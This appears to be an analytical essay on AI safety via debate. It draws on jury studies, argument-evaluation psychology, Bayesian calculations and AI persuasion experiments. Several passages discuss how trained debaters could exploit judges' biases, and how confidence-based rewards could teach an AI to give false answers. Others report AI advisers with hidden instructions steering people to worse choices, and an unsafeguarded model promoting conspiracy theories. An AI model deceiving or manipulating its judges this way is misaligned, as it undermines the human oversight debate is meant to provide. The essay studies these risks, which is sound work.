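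Another way to avoid the problem is to send observers to trials. For *Juror Decision Making* (1987), trained observers recorded the evidence in 38 sexual assault trials, and researchers interviewed 331 of the jurors. The jurors' decisions depended mainly on the evidence, particularly physical evidence and evidence of force, and considerably less on the characteristics of victims and defendants. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the votes that 3,000 jurors cast before deliberating.

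The makeup of a jury can still affect its verdict. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* finds that juries with a higher average income acquit on fewer counts, though such effects are smaller than that of the evidence. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) studied juries in Florida, where the pool of potential jurors changes from day to day more or less at random. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, and the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. So even if evidence matters more on average, juries can be heavily biased in particular cases, and trained debaters could seek out those biases.

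### Jurors often miss bad science

Conflicting expert testimony is the closest thing in a courtroom to an AI debate, because jurors have to choose between people who know far more than they do. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. If some got through, the Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit its effect.

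The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of the past three decades testing these assumptions, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, she and Bradley McAuliff asked court judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The psychologist had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as having no control group. The flaws made no difference to whether they would admit the testimony.

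Lawyers did no better with the same materials. Whatever the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude it. When they planned their cross-examination, they rarely mentioned its design, and they questioned the sound design as often as the flawed ones.

Jurors miss many of these flaws too. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial in which the defence expert described his own research on children's memory. They rated the research lower than a sound study when it had no control group, but not reliably lower when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the children.

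Bornstein and Greene are more optimistic about jurors. They cite interviews after real trials that suggest jurors analysed expert evidence methodically and discussed it at length. I think both findings can be right, because people can work carefully through a study without knowing that it needed a control group. The interviews also rely partly on jurors' descriptions of their own reasoning.

An opponent may be able to supply only some of the knowledge that jurors lack. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study hadn't measured what it was supposed to measure. It may be easy to grasp that a study had nobody to compare the treated group with, but to see why an unreliable test matters, a juror has to understand how random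 variation in the scores affects the conclusion.

### Doubting the bad expert or doubting both

An opposing expert can change a verdict by making jurors better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence, or by making them more sceptical of both. Suppose jurors rate the credibility of a sound study at 70 out of 100 and that of a flawed study at 60. If the ratings are 70 and 40 after the opposing expert testifies, the jurors have become more sensitive to quality. If they are 50 and 40, the jurors have only become more sceptical. The flawed study loses 20 points either way, so researchers who test only flawed testimony can't tell which effect occurred. They might count an expert as helpful who would have lowered the ratings of sound research just as much.

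Lora Levett and Kovera ran a mock trial in which they varied whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution. The opposing expert made jurors doubt both experts and led to more guilty verdicts. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was sound, or whether the opposing expert discussed its methods.

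This counts against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If debate judges reacted the same way, a liar's attack on a sound argument would do as much damage as an honest debater's attack on a flawed one.

General scepticism affects an AI debate differently from a trial, though. When jurors stop believing a defence expert, the prosecution benefits. In a debate both sides rely on argument, so neither gains directly if the judge comes to distrust both equally. The judge may then fall back on a prior belief, which is little use if the question was hard enough to need a debate. If this distrust also leads the judge to report less confidence, the judge might at least be better calibrated.

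In another experiment, an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive to the quality of a study. The expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and explain how each one undermined the conclusion. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the pictures and how much from the explanation. If the explanation helped, debate formats should leave room for it. A debater with 100 words per turn can say that a study has no control group, but may not have space to explain why the result could have occurred without the treatment.

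The courtroom experiments may also underestimate how much a capable opponent can help. The lawyers in Kovera's research often didn't recognise the flaws in the scientific evidence, so a real cross-examination might never mention them. A strong AI debater would probably notice a missing control group at once. It is harder to get the judge to see that the flaw matters, and to give less weight to an equally confident criticism of a sound study.

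Some legal scholars worry about juries' difficulties with experts. Edmond and San Roque say that much of the forensic science used against defendants is unreliable or of unknown reliability, and they doubt that the usual adversarial safeguards deal with it adequately.

### Do opposing sides bring out the truth?

The opposing-expert experiments add a critic to a trial that already has two sides. Other researchers have compared adversarial procedures, in which each side presents its own case, with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral official gathers and presents the evidence.

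In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates reduce the effect of bias on a verdict. They led some participants to expect guilt before the hearing. This expectation influenced the verdict less when two opposing advocates presented the case than when one neutral person did. The result supports Irving and Askell's hope that a debater can correct a judge's bias, although an expectation formed minutes earlier is easier to overcome than a lifelong prejudice.

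The same researchers found a drawback a year later, when they had law students act as lawyers and pay for pieces of evidence. Students with the weaker case searched harder than neutral investigators did, so the evidence they presented looked more balanced than it really was.

Suppose there are 20 relevant facts, 15 favouring Alice and 5 favouring Bob. A neutral investigator who presents 8 of them will typically pick 6 for Alice and 2 for Bob. If Alice's lawyer stops after finding 6, while Bob's lawyer keeps going until he has all 5, the court hears 6 facts against 5. AI debates could have the same problem, because the usual rules give each debater the same number of words, even if one has far more to say.

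Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared how well each procedure uncovers facts that one party would prefer to hide. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the damaging fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent also had some idea of it. Two copies of the same AI model usually have much the same information, so debate between them should share the adversarial procedure's advantage. The benefit is smaller when neither copy can locate the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments, or when one debater has information from training that its opponent lacks.

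### What legal training does and doesn't fix

If jurors are poor judges of experts, training debate judges may not make them any better. Court judges have years of training and practice, but according to Bornstein and Greene they are prone to the same sorts of bias as jurors.

Jurors are influenced by testimony even after the court has ruled it inadmissible and told them to disregard it. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave court judges imaginary cases to see whether they could do better. Judges who learned what one side had demanded in settlement talks, which they were supposed to ignore, decided differently from those who hadn't. So did judges who learned of a confidential conversation between a client and a lawyer. But judges did ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had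 found when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it.

So training may help people resist particular, familiar temptations without making them better at ignoring things in general. This would fit the results on flawed science, since people learn far more about confessions than about control groups in a legal career. Court judges also seldom find out whether a verdict was factually right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

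For debate, this suggests training judges on the specific tricks that debaters use, and updating the training whenever debaters learn a new one.

### How a debate judge's position differs from a juror's

In some ways a debate judge has an easier job than a juror. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model, so they are equally able. In court, one side may have the better lawyer, and Kalven and Zeisel found that this explained some of the disagreements between judges and juries. The debate judge also has a transcript to reread and doesn't see the debaters. Bornstein and Greene say that jurors respond to the attractiveness of the people involved, among other things. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) includes demeanour among the cues that may sway court judges even though they carry little information.

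If the debaters quote from a text, software can check that the words appear there, but a juror who doubts an expert's description of a published study normally has to take somebody's word for it. The debate judge's instructions can also be much simpler than a juror's. Jurors often misunderstand their instructions, and scores below 50% on comprehension tests are not unusual.

But courts protect jurors in ways that debates don't. A court judge can stop a lawyer from mentioning a defendant's criminal record, while an AI debater can say anything the experimenters haven't thought to forbid. Telling the debate judge afterwards to ignore misleading material probably won't work, given how badly jurors and court judges follow such instructions. The experimenters would have to remove the material before the debate judge reads it, which requires knowing what is misleading.

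AI debaters may also be far more capable than any lawyer and have far more verdicts to learn from. Lawyers who don't notice that a study lacks a control group can't deliberately exploit jurors' failure to notice it, but an AI debater could choose the study because jurors miss the flaw.

Jurors also remember more of the evidence as a group than individually, and a juror who has misunderstood a witness may find out during deliberation. A debate judge usually decides alone, so a misunderstanding like the one in the informal computer science debate is more likely to go unnoticed.

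## Do people weigh arguments by their quality?

Trusting debate verdicts means expecting judges to follow the better argument even when it contradicts what they already think. People do this quite well on puzzles whose answers they can check. On political questions, they can still tell good arguments from bad ones, but they also rate arguments more highly when they already accept the conclusion.

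### One sound argument can change a mind

Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

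In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave this puzzle to 215 people online, then showed each person one argument for a different answer, written by an earlier participant. Their analysis covers 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer and 19 who had given the right one for the right reason. Of the 166, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading the sound argument, and 62 of those could then explain the answer correctly. None of the 19 changed their minds after reading the unsound argument. In a similar experiment with 42 students in Paris and three other puzzles, people gave up a wrong answer in 18 of 40 cases and a right one in 0 of 35.

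Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the sound argument had persuaded people only because it seemed more impressive. They asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. In this version there really is no way to tell, so the argument for "yes" fails. Of the 26 people who got it right, only one changed her mind after reading the same arguments as before. People who were surer of a wrong answer were also no less likely to abandon it.

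In the version most like a debate, people read an argument for each answer. Of the 50 who started out wrong, 21 switched to the right answer. None of the five who started out right switched. The share of right answers rose from 9% to 47%, which is a large improvement, but most of these people would still have returned the wrong verdict.

Discussion helped more. At a Swiss university, 22% of students solved the married-person puzzle alone, and 63% got it right after talking in small groups. All 11 analysed groups in which somebody already had the right answer adopted it, including five in which only one member had it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that in larger groups a surprising right answer spread when people could argue for it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

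Trouche and colleagues left out one group that settled on the wrong answer even though a member had found the right one. The group had argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everybody, since a widow might not clearly be either. An AI assigned to defend the wrong answer could well think of the same objection. The unsound arguments in the other experiments came from people who were sincerely mistaken, and are probably much easier to resist than arguments a capable debater designs to win.

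Groups also adopted the right answer less often on some problems than on others. In an experiment with 151 French schoolchildren, when at least one child already had the right answer, the group adopted it in 14 of 15 discussions of two arithmetic problems, but in only 8 of 13 discussions of a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. In four of those 13 groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than children with some other answer, and only one of the four groups got it right.

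In an older study that Trouche and colleagues discuss, group discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem. To solve it, they had to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed (how fast something turns), which they had probably never learned. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children defending the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given what the group knew. This is worrying for debates about advanced science, because the judge may lack a concept needed to understand why the right answer is correct.

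### Political arguments get credit for their conclusions

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues studied the kind of arguments people see on social media. They asked 152 Americans how true they considered eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal or that cancel culture is bad for society. Each person then rated the quality of one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale.

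The arguments came in three types. Good ones gave strong evidence for their conclusion. Inconsistent ones put an unanswered point for the other side between two supporting points. Appeals to authority cited, for example, President Biden's support for abortion rights. On average, people rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority.

Each step on the seven-point belief scale also changed the rating by about 0.325 points in favour of the side the person agreed with. Over the six steps from one end of the scale to the other, that adds up to about 1.95 points, about a third more than the largest difference between types of argument.

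Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann reported a larger gap in *Cognition* (2026). In their first experiment, belief had roughly three times the effect of argument quality, according to Hedrih's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025). Having people rate the arguments before stating their beliefs, rather than after, made no apparent difference. In the third experiment, the inconsistent arguments for left-wing and right-wing conclusions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, but people on each side still preferred the version that ended with their own conclusion.

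These comparisons overstate the effect of belief for most pairs of people, because they compare people at opposite extremes of opinion. In the 2024 data, two people four steps apart in opinion would differ by only 1.3 points, less than the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. The result also depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments.

Strong opinions didn't seem to make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, since the gap between types of argument was much the same whatever people believed. In signal detection terms, belief biased people's judgments without clearly lowering their d′. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, likewise found that people could separate sound arguments from unsound ones but rated both higher when they believed the conclusion.

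A leaning can still decide a debate. Suppose a judge rates a claim at 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and Alice defends the claim while Bob attacks it. In the 2024 study, each step of belief added 0.30 points to arguments for a claim and took 0.35 from arguments against it. Alice therefore gains 0.60 points and Bob loses 0.70, which puts her 1.30 ahead before quality counts. If Bob's argument is good and hers is inconsistent, his advantage of 0.79 isn't enough. If she merely appeals to authority, his advantage is 1.45 and he narrowly wins. (This is only a rough guide, because nobody in the study compared two opposing arguments side by side.)

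Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same tendency among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, likewise found that readers' prior beliefs mattered more to persuasion in debates than the debaters' language did.

### Doubting evidence is different from ignoring it

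The best-known experiment on this subject seems to show that people shown mixed evidence become more extreme in their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 Stanford students with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both.

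Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the other study better by 1.8 points. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting welcome evidence easily and judging unwelcome evidence harshly. The students also reported changes in their own views, with supporters moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

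Later studies have consistently found the bias in the ratings, but the evidence for polarisation is less consistent. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, and saw polarisation when people reported how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

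Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the capital punishment experiment online as part of *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). Among 118 people who read one study on each side, supporters and opponents disagreed about the quality of the studies almost exactly as the Stanford students had. They also said they had moved further apart. But the original experiment had no control group, so it couldn't show how the evidence had affected anyone's views. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

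So people can call a study poor and still learn something from it. This is encouraging for an honest debater, because a judge who complains about the evidence against their opinion will probably still become a little less sure of that opinion. The tone of the argument may matter, though. *Confronting core issues* reports that people polarised in response to AI-written arguments against their most important political positions, but only when those arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

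### How much should an argument change someone's mind?

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use Bayes' rule to work out how convincing an everyday argument should be. On their account, this depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand and how much likelier the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

Their approach explains why some supposed fallacies are perfectly good arguments. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is hopeless, but "this drug is safe, because trials found no toxic effects" may be quite convincing. What matters is whether the trials would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose that half of all new drugs are toxic, and that a trial raises the alarm for 80% of the toxic ones and 5% of the safe ones. After an alarm, the probability that the drug is toxic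 is

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%.

If there is no alarm, the probability that it is safe is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%.

Both arguments are strong, but the one based on a positive finding is stronger. If the trial detected only 6% of toxic drugs, a clean result would be almost no evidence that a drug is safe.

People's intuitions broadly agree with Bayes' rule. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment in which 73 people found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, as the rule implies they usually should. They were also more convinced by reliable sources and by claims that were already plausible. Hahn and Oaksford later tested people's judgements of circular and slippery-slope arguments in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007).

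Some experiments compare people's answers with exact predictions. In one, people judged arguments that something was bad because Hitler had favoured it, on five topics ranging from transport to a smoking ban. They then estimated what proportions of good and bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Applying Bayes' rule to those estimates predicted 92% of the variation between topics in how convincing people found the argument. This is a fit to only five averages, so it is less precise than the figure suggests. And because people supplied the estimates themselves, their judgments could be consistent with those estimates even if the estimates were badly wrong.

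Another experiment avoids the second problem. Participants saw maps of a city on which unreliable witnesses had shaded the areas where a body might be, so the experimenters could calculate the right probabilities from those areas. Bayes' rule accounted for 91% of the variation in people's answers, much more than a model in which people average the reports.

The same reasoning can partly excuse biased assimilation. Suppose half the studies of capital punishment are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and reach it 50% of the time, by chance. Carol is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Dan thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. Both read a study that finds no deterrence.

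Given what Carol believes, a sound study would produce that result only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 50% for a worthless one. She should therefore think this study has a 26% chance of being sound (0.18 ÷ 0.68). The same calculation with Dan's beliefs gives 62%. They disagree sharply about the study's quality, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Both should still become less confident in deterrence. Allowing for the chance that the study is worthless, its result has a probability of 0.70 if there is no deterrence and 0.30 if there is. Carol's confidence should fall from 90% to 79%, and Dan's from 10% to just under 5%. Guess and Coppock found a similar pattern, in which people held opposite opinions of the evidence but changed their views in the same direction. Carol would be wrong to ignore the study because it is probably worthless, since the calculation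 already allows for that.

Still, some biased ratings are irrational. The same sentences can't be good evidence for two opposite conclusions, so the people who preferred whichever order ended with their own view were rating that argument more highly than it deserved.

### Where debate questions fall

Bayes' rule also helps to explain why puzzles and politics produce such different results. Once people understand the argument about Linda, they can see that the wrong answer is impossible, however sure of it they were before. But the evidence in a 75-word argument about gun control might at best be two or three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, so people's final views depend heavily on their initial ones.

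The experiments also measured different things. Trouche and colleagues counted how many people changed their answers, while Deans-Browne and colleagues asked people how good an argument was and never checked whether it had changed anyone's mind. Claims about whether abortion should be legal depend partly on values, so there may be no right answer for a good argument to lead people to.

AI debate questions fall between puzzles and issues like abortion. The last step of the debate about prime numbers is as easy to check as any puzzle. The question about supersonic aircraft also has a right answer, but judges can't demonstrate it to themselves from the transcript, so even a good argument should leave them with some doubt. They probably care less about aircraft than about abortion, so the arguments should influence them more. But they may not start out neutral. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues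 (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that people who evaluate a very capable AI may expect it to be right. Recursive debate is meant to turn questions like the one about aircraft into a series of puzzles.

Having little at stake can also make people judge arguments less by their quality. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave 168 students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new exam that final-year students would have to pass. Some students heard that the exam might begin soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. Compared with students who might have to take the exam, those it wouldn't affect were swayed more by the number of arguments and less by their quality.

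A stranger paid to judge a debate about aircraft has little personal stake in the answer, and so is more like a student hearing arguments about an exam they will never sit. Limiting each turn to 100 words doesn't stop a debater from swaying such a judge with the number of arguments rather than their quality, because five thin points can fit in the space an honest opponent uses to develop one good one. Paying judges for correct verdicts might make them read more carefully, although wanting the money isn't quite the same as caring about the outcome.

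AI debaters also have different incentives from people in a discussion group. Discussion seems to improve reasoning when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. AI debaters disagree because the rules require it, and the one defending the false answer gains nothing if the truth comes out. The impressive results from small groups may therefore overstate what an AI debate can achieve.

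### A judge can reason correctly and still be wrong

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice's answer is right, which makes the odds 1 to 4. It is in fact right. During the debate she presents evidence that is three times likelier if her answer is true than if it is false, and the judge gives it exactly the weight it deserves. The new odds are

(1 ÷ 4) × 3 = 3 ÷ 4,

or about 43%. The judge has become more than twice as confident in the truth, has made no mistake in weighing the evidence, and votes for Bob.

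It can be a bad idea for the judge to set aside the prior belief and vote on the debate alone. Suppose the judge gives the first of two answers a 20% chance on each of 100 questions, and these beliefs are well calibrated, so the first answer is right on 20 questions and the second on 80. Suppose also that the debate favours the first answer 60% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A result in favour of the first answer is then three times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong.

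The debate favors the first answer in 12 of the 20 cases where that answer is right and in 16 of the 80 where it is wrong. A judge who follows the debate every time gets 76 of the 100 questions right (12 + 64). A judge who combines the debate with the prior belief votes for the second answer every time and gets 80 right, missing the 20 where the first answer is right.

This defence depends on the judge's beliefs being well calibrated, and on people asking the judge ordinary questions. If trained debaters steer towards questions on which people are confidently wrong, the prior belief does harm. When the evidence is *k* times likelier if the true answer is right, a judge who reasons correctly picks that answer only if they gave it a chance of more than

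1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

to begin with. For *k* = 3 this is 25%. Evidence ten times likelier would be enough for any judge who started above about 9%.

The accuracy of a group of judges therefore depends on their starting beliefs as well as on the debate. Suppose half of them give the true answer a 20% chance and half give it 60%. After evidence with a ratio of 3, the first half reach 43% and the second half 82%. Accuracy stays at 50%, although every judge has moved towards the truth and the average probability they give the true answer has risen from 40% to 62%. If all the judges had started at 48%, evidence with a ratio of only 1.1 would have taken them just past 50% and raised accuracy from 0% to 100%.

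Judges may therefore have learned a lot from a debate even if the study reports no gain in accuracy, or very little even if it reports a large one. Knowing what the judges believed beforehand helps in interpreting these results. Carro and colleagues, for example, arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so their results don't directly show what would happen with judges who are usually right. Recchia and colleagues planned to measure separately whether the probabilities people assigned moved towards the right answer and whether their final choices were correct.

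Developers who train an AI on verdicts also have to choose between these outcomes. If the reward depends only on winning, Alice gets no more for raising the judge's confidence in her answer from 20% to 43% than for saying nothing. If it depends on the judge's confidence, as in Bowman's version, she gets more for a good argument than for a poor one, so she has a reason to improve it. But the judge still ends up 57% confident in the false answer, which gets the larger reward. An AI that can choose which answer to give will therefore learn to give the false one on questions like this, even if every judge weighs the evidence perfectly.

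## Does the more persuasive side tend to be right?

Training debaters to win verdicts makes them more persuasive, but it makes the verdicts more accurate only if it helps the honest debater more than the liar. In one-on-one conversations, AI is already more persuasive than expert humans and, unless restricted to the truth, seems to argue about as effectively for false claims as for true ones. A debate could turn out differently because the liar faces an equally skilled opponent.

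### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the toughest comparison with humans. People rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points. AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

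Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

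The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that leading chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

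These experiments all tested open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these people had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

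Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. But a debate judge has agreed to sit through two, so the larger estimates from survey experiments are more relevant to debate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading doesn't help much in a debate, because the judge gives a verdict within minutes.

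### Facts persuade people, and so do false facts

Much of the hope that truth has an advantage comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people across all conditions, the standard conversation lowered average confidence from 80.5 to 69.6.

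The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Confidence fell about as much when the AI only set out to inform, when people knew it was trying to change their minds, and when the experimenters presented the exchange as a debate between the person and the AI. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was making the AI persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, in which case confidence fell by just 3.8 points.

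This is good news for an honest debater with good evidence. But the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the experiment can't show whether people were responding to true facts or to anything that looked like a fact.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and assigned an AI to argue either for or against it. The AI was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, while arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically different, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

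People even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. They also found the AI that promoted the theories more collaborative and informative. This may partly be because the AI was agreeing with something they already half believed.

The true side's one advantage was that it produced more large shifts in belief. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Large shifts may not matter much for a judge who begins near 50%, because a small shift is enough to settle the verdict. They matter more for a judge who begins confidently wrong, but everyone in this experiment began unsure, so it can't show whether confidently wrong people would shift as much.

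An ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place did much the same as the altered one. The picture changed when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6. The share of plainly false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 23% with the ordinary model to 6%. So truth had a clear advantage once both sides had to stick to it. (Even then, the AI could still mislead some people with selected true facts.)

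People seem unable to enforce this rule for themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

AI advisers can also steer people towards a worse choice and leave them feeling well advised. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or emotional problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases, and most people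 still called them helpful. The experiment compared them with a neutral adviser, not one promoting the best option, so it doesn't show whether a good option would have been easier to promote.

### Is it the number of claims that counts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is persuasive because it makes many claims. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

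*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. A model trained or prompted to produce more facts may run out of true ones, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods persuade better.

The conspiracy experiments cast some doubt on this explanation. In one version, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies and reduced its claims from about 26 per conversation to 18. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as in the standard version. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect of quantity. The result still suggests that a few relevant facts can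 produce most of the effect when they answer the reasons a person gave. AI debaters usually don't know the judge's reasons, so they may have to rely more on quantity.

Word limits would stop either debater from making 37 claims. The slowed-down AI made about one claim for every 29 words, so at that rate a debater with three turns of 100 words could make about ten. If an opponent needs 40 words to explain what is wrong with a claim, answering seven would use up almost all of their 300 words and leave no room to make their own case. An honest debater would have to refute the few claims that matter and hope that the judge doesn't hold the unanswered ones against them.

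### Two persuasive debaters may cancel out

These experiments don't settle what happens when two AIs argue against each other. The first reason is that only the person being persuaded could reply to the AI, and people don't argue back very hard, whereas in a debate the opponent does that. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind.

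The second reason is that a verdict depends on the difference between the two sides. If fluent writing makes any answer seem more convincing, two equally fluent debaters gain no advantage over each other from it. The judge then has to compare their other differences, and the main one might be that one answer is true and the other is false.

In the signal detection model, d′ measures how much stronger an impression the right answer leaves on average. If persuasive technique strengthens the impressions of both answers equally, the increases cancel out when the judge compares them. Accuracy then stays the same however persuasive the debaters become, at 76% for a d′ of 1.

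But a technique may work brilliantly in one debate and fall flat in another. If its effect varies at random from debate to debate, with a standard deviation of τ for each side, accuracy becomes

Φ(d′ ÷ √(2(1 + τ²))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. For τ = 1, accuracy falls from 76% to 69%, and for τ = 2 it falls to 62%. The truth is as helpful as before, but the noise hides it.

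A third possibility is that some techniques work better for wrong answers. A liar can invent whatever evidence the judge would find most convincing, while an honest debater has to use real evidence. If this gives the wrong answer an advantage of 1.5 standard deviations, it outweighs a d′ of 1, and accuracy drops to 36%.

Each possibility implies a different trend in accuracy as debaters become more persuasive. If technique cancels out, accuracy should stay level, or rise if the debaters get better at finding real evidence. If technique adds noise, accuracy should drift towards 50% but not below it. If technique favours liars, accuracy can fall below 50%. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive AI debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which fits the first prediction best.

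Debating the same question again from scratch would also help to tell noise from bias. Averaging the impressions from nine fresh debates would raise accuracy from 62% to 83% in the noisy example, but lower it from 36% to 14% in the example where liars have an advantage. Asking nine people to read the same transcript is a weaker test, because a lucky turn of phrase might impress all of them.

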